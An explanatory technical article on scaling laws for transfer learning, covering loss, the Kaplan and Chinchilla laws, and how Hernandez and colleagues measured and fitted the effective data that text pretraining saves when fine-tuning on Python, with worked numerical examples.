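# Scaling laws for transfer: how much fine-tuning data pretraining saves

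## Pretraining, fine-tuning and how loss falls with data

Scaling laws for transfer are empirical formulas for how much a neural network, usually a language model, gains on one kind of data from earlier training on another. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large and general body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller collection from the target domain, such as Python code or medical notes. Training from scratch instead starts the same network from random values and uses only the target data. A pretrained network usually needs less target data than one trained from scratch to reach the same performance, sometimes far less. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI expressed this advantage as an amount of data. For models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on a small amount of Python, that amount followed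 a simple formula in the size of the model and the size of the fine-tuning set.

Such a formula is useful in practice because target data is often scarce or expensive. It also bears on the harder question of how much of a skill comes from pretraining. If a model learns a skill from very little fine-tuning data, pretraining may already have supplied most of it. Both uses require some familiarity with loss and how it falls as data grows.

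### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and model size, N, is a count of them. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because the trends were cleaner without them. The 2021 work on transfer also excluded them.

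Cross-entropy loss measures how good these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their losses would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 nats, for an average of 1.07. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible on real text because the preceding text rarely determines the next token completely.

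According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay from November 2026, the company still tracks pretraining progress mainly by loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and to below 0.8 for recent models. These losses were measured on OpenAI's internal codebase, so they can't be compared with losses on web text. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same test text, tokenized in the same way.

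The loss that matters is measured on held-out text, which the experimenters keep out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this. Loss on the training text can keep falling for a long time, partly because a large network can memorise that text. Held-out loss falls at first, then flattens and may rise again. By then the network is overfitting, which means it is learning accidental patterns in its training sample that do not recur elsewhere. A simple remedy is early stopping, which ends the training run when held-out loss no longer falls. For limited datasets, Kaplan and colleagues, and later Hernandez and colleagues, report the loss at that stopping point, not after a fixed number of steps.

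### Power laws in data and model size

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For large models with a limited dataset of D tokens, Kaplan and colleagues found

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D, with α_D ≈ 0.095 and D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α_D log D_c − α_D log D, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α_D on a chart whose axes are both logarithmic. The constant D_c has no deep meaning, because it changes with the vocabulary. The exponent α_D determines how quickly loss falls as data grows, and here it is small. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94. Ten times the data reduces the loss by about a fifth, and halving the loss would take roughly 1,500 times as much data.

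The same arithmetic converts a reduction in loss into an equivalent increase in data, which is one reason to measure the benefit of pretraining in data. Under this law, if pretraining lowers the loss on a task by 6%, it has the same effect as doubling the dataset, and a 20% reduction has the same effect as a tenfold increase. Because the exponent is small, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in data, and small errors in the loss lead to large errors in the data estimate.

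A straight line on such a chart describes only the range that was measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of the 2020 results more to the length of the range than to the size of the exponents, because the long range let researchers use cheap models to predict how an expensive one would perform. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

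They also combined model size and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

Their fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The first term in the bracket represents a shortage of parameters and the second a shortage of data. As N grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the loss becomes a power law in D alone. Likewise, as D grows without limit, the loss becomes a power law in N. Kaplan and colleagues chose the form for this property, and so that changing the vocabulary would only rescale the loss. The two terms are asymmetric because they also assumed that overfitting shrinks in proportion to 1/D when D is large, an assumption they called more speculative. The fit was excellent except on their smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass over the data took only 40 parameter updates. They suggested that so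 little data might be a different regime, and many fine-tuning sets are even smaller.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, replaced the bracket with a plain sum:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little data. Because of the floor E, total loss now bends on log-log axes, and only the excess over the relevant floor gives a straight line. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and found that those values fitted them badly. The original team confirmed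 that the cause was partly rounding and partly an optimiser that had stopped too early. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a floor of 1.82 nats, with the model-size and data terms adding about 0.08 each. The change in β matters when converting loss into data, because halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data with the published exponent and only six or seven times as much with the corrected one.

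The two groups also disagreed about how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Chinchilla supported this finding by outperforming Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to the earlier practice of using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that found other causes, including whether embedding parameters were counted and how carefully the small models were tuned. Scaling laws of this kind therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

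The details of both formulas are now out of date, but in 2026 laboratories still fit such curves to many small runs and forecast the loss of a large one to choose its model size and training length. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that Hoffmann's sum is accurate in the middle of the range but errs by several percent where N and D are most out of balance. They corrected this by restoring an interaction between N and D like the one in Kaplan's formula.

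### When the data runs out

Either formula implies that a larger model cannot make up for a small dataset indefinitely. Kaplan's, with the fitted values above, gives these losses in nats per token:

| Parameters | 1 billion tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| 10 million | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.32 |

At a million parameters the limit on data hardly matters, because the network is too small to use more. As models grow, the losses in the columns diverge. Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.44 nats with unlimited data but by only 0.17 with a billion tokens. This is the data-limited regime, and with a billion tokens no model, however large, gets below 2.74. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to avoid a noticeable increase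 in loss from limited data, so a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data. By that rule, a billion tokens is enough only for models of up to about 15 million parameters.

The formula describes the loss approaching a floor, but when Hernandez and colleagues trained ever larger networks from scratch on a fixed amount of Python, the loss stopped improving altogether. Models first pretrained on text kept improving with size on the same Python, though more slowly when there was little Python data. On a small dataset, pretraining therefore reduces the loss by more as the model grows, rather than by a fixed amount.

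Hoffmann's form also assumes that every training token is new, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. Training on a small target set usually means repeating it several times, and that case has its own formulas.

### Counting the saving in labels

Researchers described the advantage of pretraining in terms of data before anyone fitted a law to it. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced ULMFiT, a method for turning a language model into a classifier. Howard and Ruder pretrained a three-layer recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 28,595 Wikipedia articles containing 103 million words. They fine-tuned it as a language model on text from the target task, then fine-tuned it again, with new output layers, to predict labels. They also trained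 models from scratch on labelled sets of different sizes to find how much data was needed to match the pretrained model's error rate.

With 100 labelled film reviews from the IMDb dataset, the pretrained network matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. On AG, a set of news articles in four topics, the factor was twenty. The better-known factor of 100, which the paper's abstract gives without qualification, holds only for IMDb, and only when the language model could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. With 100,000 unlabelled articles, the factor on AG rose to fifty. Part of the hundredfold reduction in labelled data therefore came from additional text in the target domain rather than from Wikipedia, so the tenfold and twentyfold figures more fairly measure what general pretraining contributed.

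Those figures cover only one amount of data, 100 labels. When Howard and Ruder used all the training labels, pretraining on Wikipedia cut the error rate from 10.67% to 5.69% on TREC-6 (about 5,500 questions), from 5.63% to 5.00% on IMDb (25,000 reviews) and from 5.52% to 5.38% on AG (120,000 articles). The tasks differ in more than size, so this is only suggestive evidence that pretraining helps most when target data is scarce. All these results come from one network of one size, so they don't show how the saving changes as models grow.

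Hernandez and colleagues also matched fine-tuned networks against ones trained from scratch, but varied both the network size and the amount of fine-tuning data. They replaced the classifier's error rate with held-out loss on Python, which needs no labels and changes smoothly. For each fine-tuned model, they asked how much additional Python a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred. The same measure can be used for any pair of domains to describe how much target data pretraining replaces.

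## How effective data transferred is defined and measured

Measuring effective data transferred takes two sets of networks with the same design and size, one trained on Python from scratch and the other pretrained on text. Hernandez and colleagues used 22 billion characters of Python from public GitHub repositories, kept 3% of it for testing, and counted all data in characters. For a single model size, the procedure has four steps:

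1. Train the network from scratch on several different amounts of Python, with early stopping. The results form a curve of loss against data.
2. Pretrain a network of the same size on text, fine-tune it on D_F characters of Python, and record its held-out loss.
3. Find the amount of data at which the from-scratch curve has that same loss. This is the total effective data, D_E.
4. Subtract the fine-tuning data to get the effective data transferred, D_T = D_E − D_F.

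The data multiplier, D_E / D_F, is how many times larger pretraining effectively makes the fine-tuning set. When D_T is much larger than D_F, the multiplier is close to D_T / D_F, and Hernandez and colleagues use that approximation for small datasets.

The losses in this table are invented. They describe one network size, and the last three columns follow from the two columns of losses.

| Python characters | Loss from scratch | Loss after pretraining | D_E | D_T | Multiplier |
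|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.00 | 1.70 | 32 million | 31 million | 32 |
| 10 million | 2.00 | 1.45 | 83 million | 73 million | 8.3 |
| 100 million | 1.40 | 1.28 | 460 million | 360 million | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 1.22 | 1.21 | 3.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 1.20 | 1.21 | 3.2 billion | −6.8 billion | 0.32 |

In the first row, the pretrained network reaches a loss of 1.70 after fine-tuning on a million characters. No from-scratch run has exactly that loss, so D_E has to be interpolated between the run on 10 million characters, which reached 2.00, and the run on 100 million, which reached 1.40. A loss of 1.70 is halfway between the two. The halfway point between 10 million and 100 million is 32 million on a logarithmic axis, which is the D_E in the table, and 55 million on a linear axis. The choice of axis therefore changes the answer by a factor of 1.7, and the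 only real remedy is to train more from-scratch networks at dataset sizes in between.

In Hernandez and colleagues' illustrative example, a 40-million-parameter network fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python had a D_T about 1,000 times its D_F, so pretraining was equivalent to roughly 300 million additional characters of Python.

A similar measure had appeared in computer vision a year earlier. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, counted labelled images instead of characters and matched accuracy instead of loss. They defined the utility of pretraining at n labels as

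U(n) = n̂ / n − 1,

where n̂ is the number of labels with which a from-scratch network equals the accuracy of the pretrained one. In the notation used for text, U is exactly D_T / D_F, so a multiplier of 32 is a utility of 31. On their synthetic images, utility was high when labels were few and tended to fall as labels increased. In the most common outcome it reached zero while the from-scratch network was still improving.

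### Loss gaps and data gaps

Effective data transferred (D_T) is the horizontal distance between the two curves on a chart, which is the difference in data at the same loss. The vertical distance is the difference in loss at the same amount of data. One distance can grow while the other shrinks. In the invented table, the gap in loss shrinks from 1.30 nats at a million characters to 0.01 at a billion, while D_T grows from 31 million characters to 2.2 billion. This happens because the from-scratch curve flattens, so even a tiny further improvement would take a great deal more Python.

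Real curves show the same effect. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training on a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, and converted each final loss into an amount of data using a reference curve from nanochat, an open-source codebase for training small language models. The baseline reached a loss of 3.048 and the paper's own method reached 3.003. On the reference curve, those losses correspond to 997 million and 1,196 million tokens, so an improvement of only 0.044 nats is equivalent to about 20% more data. These token counts are not measurements of D_T, because neither method involved pretraining on another domain and the reference curve takes the best of three model sizes at each point.

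Some researchers prefer to report improvements as amounts of data instead of differences in loss. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, argue that comparing losses directly gives a misleading impression of how large an improvement is. They found that mixing general web text back in during fine-tuning could have the same effect as using up to 1.87 times as much target data. This figure is the ratio of the effective amounts of data with and without the web text. They used a ratio because a single effective amount depends heavily on the reference runs used to calculate it.

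The vertical gap is more useful to someone with a fixed dataset who wants to know how much better a pretrained model will do, and the horizontal gap is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for more data. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026), which concerns satellite radar images, reports both. On three of its four tasks, the gain in accuracy was largest with 5–10% of the labels. To measure the saving in labels, the paper compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on the full dataset. The pretrained networks matched them with between 10% and 25% of the labels on two tasks and between 25% and 50% on the other two, which gives multipliers of 4 to 10 and 2 to 4. The ranges are wide because the paper gives the label fractions tested on either side of the match and doesn't interpolate between them.

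Each multiplier is measured at one point on the fine-tuned curve, and it is the same at every point only if the two curves have the same floor and the same exponent. If the from-scratch loss is E + B₁ / D^β and the pretrained loss is E + B₂ / D^β, the multiplier is (B₁ / B₂)^(1/β) at every D. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of this kind between two training recipes. It estimates that a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the paper's best recipe at 200 million tokens, and its fitted curves predict that the advantage persists with larger datasets. When models pretrained on text are fine-tuned on Python, the multiplier falls as D_F grows, so a statement such as "pretraining is worth thirty times the data" means little without the dataset size and the model size.

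Another option is to average the horizontal gap over a range of performance. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, did this for two ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model, one with a written prompt and one with a new output layer. They measured the area between the two curves over the range of accuracy that both reached, then divided it by the height of that range. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples, give or take 540. However, the average depends on an arbitrary choice of accuracy scale. When they rescaled the accuracy axis to emphasise gains close to convergence, the prompt's advantage rose on two tasks and fell on two others. Measuring D_T at a single point avoids this problem, because any rescaling of loss that preserves its order doesn't move the matching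 point.

### The low-data regime

Since the from-scratch curve eventually flattens, the measure works best before that happens. Hernandez and colleagues defined a boundary for each model size. D(N) is the amount of data with which a network of N parameters reaches 99% of the performance that unlimited data would give it. In terms of loss,

L(∞) = 0.99 × L(D(N)),

so at D(N) the loss is still about 1% above its limit. The low-data regime covers datasets of up to 10% of D(N).

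If the last from-scratch loss in the invented table, 1.20, is also the limit, then D(N) is the amount of data at which the loss equals 1.20 / 0.99, or 1.212. By interpolation, that is about 2.5 billion characters. The low-data regime then ends at 250 million characters, so it includes only the first three of the five rows.

Hernandez and colleagues did not have unlimited data, so they used their full Python dataset in its place. They plotted loss against model size for the full dataset and for smaller portions of it. The curve for a smaller portion nearly matches the full-dataset curve when models are small, but the two separate as the models grow. The largest model size at which the two curves were still within the chosen tolerance gave one pair of values, N and D(N). They fitted a line through many such pairs to get D(N) for any model size.

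The tolerance was 99% for networks trained from scratch but 95% for fine-tuned ones. Hernandez and colleagues call the difference a judgement call, based on how the final fit looked and on the noisier crossing points of the fine-tuned curves. In the invented table, a 95% rule would lower D(N) from 2.5 billion characters to about 580 million, and the third row would no longer be in the low-data regime. They estimated that D(N) was similar for pretrained and from-scratch networks, but that comparison is loose because the tolerances differ, and they describe the fit itself as noisy. The 10% boundary is best read as a rough guide to where the measure is reliable, and the formula they later fitted covers only the points below it.

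### Where the reading breaks down

The most common problem is a nearly flat from-scratch curve, where a small error in loss causes a large error in D_E. The error in D_E, in powers of ten, is the error in loss divided by the amount the loss falls for each tenfold increase in data. In the invented table, the loss falls by 0.60 between 10 and 100 million characters, so an error of 0.005 nats changes D_E by about 2%. Between 1 and 10 billion characters, the loss falls by only 0.02, so the same error changes D_E by a factor of 1.8. The multiplier of 3.2 in the fourth row could then be anything from 1.8 to 5.6.

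On the nanochat curve that Mandal and colleagues used, an error of 0.01 nats corresponds to about one million tokens between 100 and 200 million tokens, and about 96 million between 1.8 and 2 billion. Hernandez and colleagues say their own interpolation is poorly conditioned when data is plentiful, because the curves there almost overlap. They give this as one reason their results became irregular outside the low-data regime. The other is that careful tuning, of which they had done little, probably matters more there.

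Fitting a smooth formula to the from-scratch runs reduces the noise but makes the answer depend on the formula. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. To estimate how much extra data a new training method was worth, they fitted four scaling laws to the same 20 baseline runs. They estimated that very large models trained with the new method on 200 million tokens would reach a loss of 2.956. Depending on the law, the baseline method would need 1.06, 1.34, 1.40 or 1.47 times as much data to match that loss. The lowest figure came from Hoffmann's sum, which fitted the runs worst, with a typical error of 0.027 nats. Xu and colleagues preferred the law that gave 1.34, because its error was 0.008 nats and it best predicted runs left out of the fitting. The three laws other than Hoffmann's all had errors below 0.025 nats, but their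 estimates still ranged from 34% to 47% more data.

Hernandez and colleagues tried to fit Kaplan's combined law to their from-scratch Python runs, but the fit was too poor to use, so they calculated D_E by interpolating between actual runs.

Interpolation gives no answer when the fine-tuned network has a lower loss than every from-scratch run. If the fourth row of the table had shown 1.19 instead of 1.21, no amount of Python data on the curve would match it. The from-scratch network might reach that loss with more data than anyone tried, or it might never reach it. Newell and Deng set the utility to infinity when no number of labels would be enough. Le Scao and Rush reported a lower bound when they met a related difficulty on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task where the weaker method never learned to do better than always giving the most common answer. A third approach is to train the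 reference runs on much more data. Kotha and Liang compared methods at 4 million target tokens but ran their reference method on up to 64 million, so every loss they needed to convert fell within the measured range. They fitted a power law with a floor to those runs.

When D_F is zero, the pretrained network predicts Python without any fine-tuning. Its loss can still be matched to that of a from-scratch run, so D_E is defined and equals D_T, but the multiplier is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. The 2021 formula makes D_T proportional to a power of D_F, so it wrongly gives zero transfer in this case, even though pretrained models do better than chance on Python. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the case as fine-tuning on a single character.

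The reading can also give a negative D_T, as in the last row of the table, where a pretrained network fine-tuned on 10 billion characters of Python does only as well as a from-scratch network would with 3.2 billion. Negative values are legitimate, and Hernandez and colleagues found some for small networks with large datasets. Their size is not very reliable, however, because they always come from comparing losses on the flat part of the curve. In the table, a loss difference of 0.01 nats produces the entire −6.8 billion. The plots that test the 2021 formula beyond the low-data regime omit negative values, which cannot appear on a logarithmic axis.

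### What stays fixed and what is left out

Both networks in a comparison have the same architecture, number of parameters and test set, so D_T does not mix the benefit of pretraining with the benefit of a larger model. D_T also depends on the direction of transfer, so pretraining on text and fine-tuning on Python gives a different value than the reverse would. A badly tuned from-scratch network makes D_T look larger, because it needs more data to reach any given loss.

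D_T measures how many characters of Python pretraining replaced, and does not include the amount of pretraining data. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained on 24 billion characters of text. For the network of 40 million parameters, which had a D_T of about 300 million, that is about 80 characters of text for each character of Python saved. This ratio is not fixed, because a larger model or a different D_F would change D_T even if the pretraining text stayed the same. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that includes the number of pretraining steps, so the effect of more pretraining can be examined.

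Web text contains some code, and because the measure excludes pretraining data, any Python in that text counts as transfer. Hernandez and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, their larger pretrained models did about as well on Python as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text dataset, or roughly 70 million characters, possibly because 0.3% of the text was Python. To test this, they added a known 0.3% of Python to the pretraining data. If hidden code explained the whole effect, the effective data should have doubled, but it grew 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer from text.

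The result rules out simple counting, but the argument is weaker than it looks. The added Python raised the effective data by about 3.5 times its size. If Python hidden in the text had the same effect for its size, it would have needed to make up less than 0.1% of the text to produce the original measurement.

### Compute

D_T also leaves out pretraining compute, which matters for claims that fine-tuning takes little compute. Hernandez and colleagues compared how much compute pretrained and from-scratch networks needed to reach a given loss on Python, counting only the compute spent on Python. With 300 million characters, fine-tuning reached a lower loss for the same compute, and its advantage widened sharply as the networks grew. On their smallest dataset, 100,000 tokens, fine-tuning also needed two to five times fewer passes through the data.

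With 10 billion characters, the best achievable trade-off between computation and loss was similar for fine-tuning and training from scratch. Fine-tuning was still easier to do well, because a pretrained network stayed close to that trade-off for most of its training, while a from-scratch network of a given size was close to it only briefly. For the smallest networks with the most data, fine-tuning was less efficient and ended at a worse loss.

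Counting the computation used for pretraining would reverse the result for a single task. For networks of the same size, training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. One pass over the 24 billion characters of pretraining text therefore takes about 80 times as much computation as one pass over 300 million characters of Python, and about eight times as much as ten passes. Leaving pretraining out is reasonable for anyone who starts from an existing model or can use the pretrained model for many tasks, but it is misleading for someone deciding whether to pretrain a model for one purpose. Even then, extra computation cannot always replace pretraining, because large networks trained from scratch stop improving when Python data is scarce.

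## The 2021 power law from text to Python

Hernandez and colleagues measured D_T for many combinations of network size and fine-tuning set, and found that one formula described it well when Python was scarce:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Both amounts of data are in characters of Python. They fitted the constants for two kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
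| Half text, half code in other languages | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

All the exponents are well below 1, so the saving grows more slowly than either the model or the fine-tuning set.

### The training runs

Hernandez and colleagues trained some networks on Python from scratch, others on text followed by Python, and the rest on an equal mix of text and non-Python code followed by Python. The text was 24 billion characters from web pages, English Wikipedia and books available online. The non-Python code was 240 billion characters, about 70% of it C, Java, JavaScript and C++. The researchers drew fine-tuning sets of different sizes from 22 billion characters of Python.

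Model size and dataset size each varied over four orders of magnitude. The formula describes the points in the low-data regime, which cover more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. Every run continued to its early-stopping point. All the networks were transformers, with learning rates and other settings close to those Kaplan and colleagues had used for text.

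Those settings were poorly suited to small datasets. Each update used a batch of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. The smallest fine-tuning set had only 100,000 tokens, so a single batch contained the whole set about five times. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was meant to rise gradually over the first 3,000 updates, which would have taken nearly 16,000 passes through the smallest set. Networks with little data reached their best loss and stopped while the learning rate was still rising, and Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that this could have distorted the results.

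### A fit of fits

Hernandez and colleagues found the formula by trying several kinds of plot. Plotting effective data on logarithmic axes gave rather noisy lines. The ratio D_T / D_F looked more promising once they scaled it by D(N), the amount of data a network of size N can use. The pattern was clearest when they plotted the fraction of the total effective data that came from transfer, D_T / (D_F + D_T), on a logit axis.

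The logit of a fraction p is log(p / (1 − p)). It stretches both ends of the scale, so 99% and 99.9% are about as far apart as 90% and 99%. For this fraction, p / (1 − p) is D_T / D_F. A straight line when the logit is plotted against log N therefore means D_T / D_F is a power law in model size.

Hernandez and colleagues fitted one line for each size of fine-tuning set and noticed that the slopes were all about 0.38. They then fixed the slope at that value, which left one number, N*, to describe each line:

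D_T / (D_F + D_T) = 1 / (1 + (N* / N)^0.38)

N* is the model size at which half of the effective data comes from transfer. The second stage fitted N* as a power of D_F, giving each fine-tuning set size equal weight regardless of how many networks it included. Rearranging the equation gives D_T / D_F = (N / N*)^0.38, and substituting the fitted N* produces the formula for D_T.

With the coefficients for text, N* is about 1 million parameters for 100 million characters of Python and about 145 million parameters for a billion characters. The formula fails close to the first of these values. On the datasets above 100 million characters, networks of a million parameters did better when trained from scratch, so their D_T was negative, which the formula cannot give because all its factors are positive. Hernandez and colleagues call this harm from pretraining "ossification". They also found that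 the fit broke down outside the low-data regime, though less severely for the networks pretrained only on text.

The formula fits the data in the low-data regime impressively well, given how few constants it has. However, the authors chose its form after looking at the data, and they give no error bars for the coefficients. Other experiments are therefore needed to test how well it predicts new cases.

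### Worked values

For a network of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the calculation is

D_T = 19,000 × (3 × 10^5)^0.18 × (4 × 10^7)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10^8.

Pretraining on text is therefore worth about 140 million characters of Python, and the data multiplier is about 475. The measured curves gave a multiplier of about 1,000, so the fitted formula is low by a factor of about two. The difference looks small as a share of the effective data, with pretraining supplying 99.8% by the formula and 99.9% by the curves. But under Kaplan's law for text, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%, which is noticeable. The formula is better suited to showing how the saving changes over a wide range than to predicting it for a particular model.

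Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and the data multiplier rises by the same factor. Ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by only 10^0.18, or 1.5. As the saving is now spread over ten times as much data, the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6. This is the formula

D_T / D_F = k · N^β / D_F^(1−α),

in which D_F has the exponent 0.82 in the denominator. Someone who goes from 300,000 characters to 3 million still gains from pretraining, and in absolute terms gains more than before, but the multiplier drops from about 475 to about 73.

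The same formula explains why pretrained networks kept improving with size on a fixed amount of Python after from-scratch networks had stopped. A from-scratch network has only D_F of data whatever its size, while a pretrained network's effective data grows with N^0.38.

### Exchanging parameters for data

Since β is about twice α, Hernandez and colleagues conclude that increasing the model size by a factor of 10 is worth about as much as increasing the fine-tuning data by a factor of 100. To find the exact exchange rate, set the two effects on D_T equal. A tenfold increase in N multiplies D_T by 10^β, and a c-fold increase in D_F multiplies it by c^α, so

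c = 10^(β/α) = 10^(0.38/0.18) ≈ 130.

The exchange rate is sensitive to errors in α because α is in the denominator of an exponent. If α were 0.15, c would be about 340, and if it were 0.21, c would be about 65. With the coefficients for the mixture of text and code, c is about 9,000, mainly because extra fine-tuning data hardly changes D_T when α is 0.096.

Models of different sizes can also have the same D_T but different losses, because each D_T is relative to a from-scratch network of the same size. A larger network usually reaches a lower loss from the same effective data, so in terms of loss, a tenfold increase in parameters is worth somewhat more than the exchange rate suggests, at least while the formula holds. The larger model also costs more to pretrain, and more to run for everyone who uses it afterwards.

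Hernandez and colleagues suggest a practical use for these exponents when more data would be expensive to collect, for instance when people have to judge which of two summaries is better. A team could fine-tune a model on 1% and 10% of its existing data, then fine-tune models of different sizes on all of it. The results would show how much performance depends on data and on model size, and so whether to spend next on labels or on a larger model. The Python coefficients would not need to hold for summaries, since the team would measure its own.

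### What the constants mean

Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. They call this proximity "directed" because it depends on the direction of transfer. They interpret β as depending on the architecture and the target distribution but not on the pretraining data, and suggest that it measures how well the architecture generalises on that target.

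A limiting case supports the first interpretation and counts against the second. Suppose the network is pretrained on P characters of Python and then fine-tuned on D_F more. If the order of training makes no difference, the network has trained on P + D_F characters of Python, so D_T equals P however large D_F is. Then α = 0, as it should for the closest possible distributions. But D_T also equals P for every model size, so β = 0 too. Only the pretraining data has changed, not the architecture or the target, so β must depend on the pretraining data, at least in this extreme case.

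The case also shows that α is a poor measure of the size of the saving. Pretraining on a thousand characters of Python and pretraining on a billion both give α = 0, but the billion characters save a million times as much. The exponent α describes how the saving changes as fine-tuning data is added. At α = 0, pretraining is worth a fixed number of characters, and at α = 1, it multiplies the effective size of every fine-tuning set by the same factor. That factor can be enormous, so a large α doesn't necessarily mean poor transfer.

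The experimental support for either interpretation comes from one comparison. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data lowered α from 0.18 to 0.096, as expected if smaller values mean closer distributions, and left β at 0.38. However, the experiment compared only two pretraining mixtures, and half of the second was the same kind of text as the first. It also used only one target and one architecture, so it could not test whether β changes with either. A constant β across such similar mixtures is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

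Later work differs from this account. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to heart recordings and found that α was larger for tasks closer to the pretraining task and that β was negative. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* uses a different constant, the transfer gap, to measure directed proximity. The transfer gap is the part of the error coefficient that remains however much pretraining data is added.

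The third constant, k, is harder to interpret because its units depend on α. For the formula's units to match, k must be in characters to the power 1 − α, divided by parameters to the power β. Since α differs between the two rows of coefficients, the two values of k are in different units. With data counted in characters, k is 11 times larger for the mixture than for text. With the same data counted in millions of characters, k would be about 0.79 for the mixture and 0.23 for text, a ratio of 3.5, even though the networks are the same.

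A fair comparison uses D_T at a stated amount of fine-tuning data. These are the formula's predictions for 40 million parameters:

| Python characters (D_F) | D_T, text | D_T, text and code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 million | 163 million | 11 |
| 300,000 | 142 million | 546 million | 3.8 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 681 million | 3.2 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 849 million | 2.6 |

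The ratio is the same for every model size because β is the same in both rows. It equals the ratio of the two k values only for a dataset of one character, far smaller than any in the experiment. Hernandez and colleagues describe a modest increase of about ten times from adding other programming languages, but that figure applies only to the one-character case. For datasets of the size they used, the increase is closer to three times.

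They took the modest increase as evidence that training on Python itself is much better than training on other programming languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found something similar with far more data. They trained models on 64 billion tokens of Python plus another 64 billion tokens of either the same Python repeated or a different language. Compared with repeating the Python, adding Java slightly lowered the loss on Python, but adding JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go or Rust raised it by about 1% to 3%. These models trained on both languages together, without a separate fine-tuning stage, so the result is more relevant to the value of other languages as training data than to the formula for D_T.

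### From effective data back to loss

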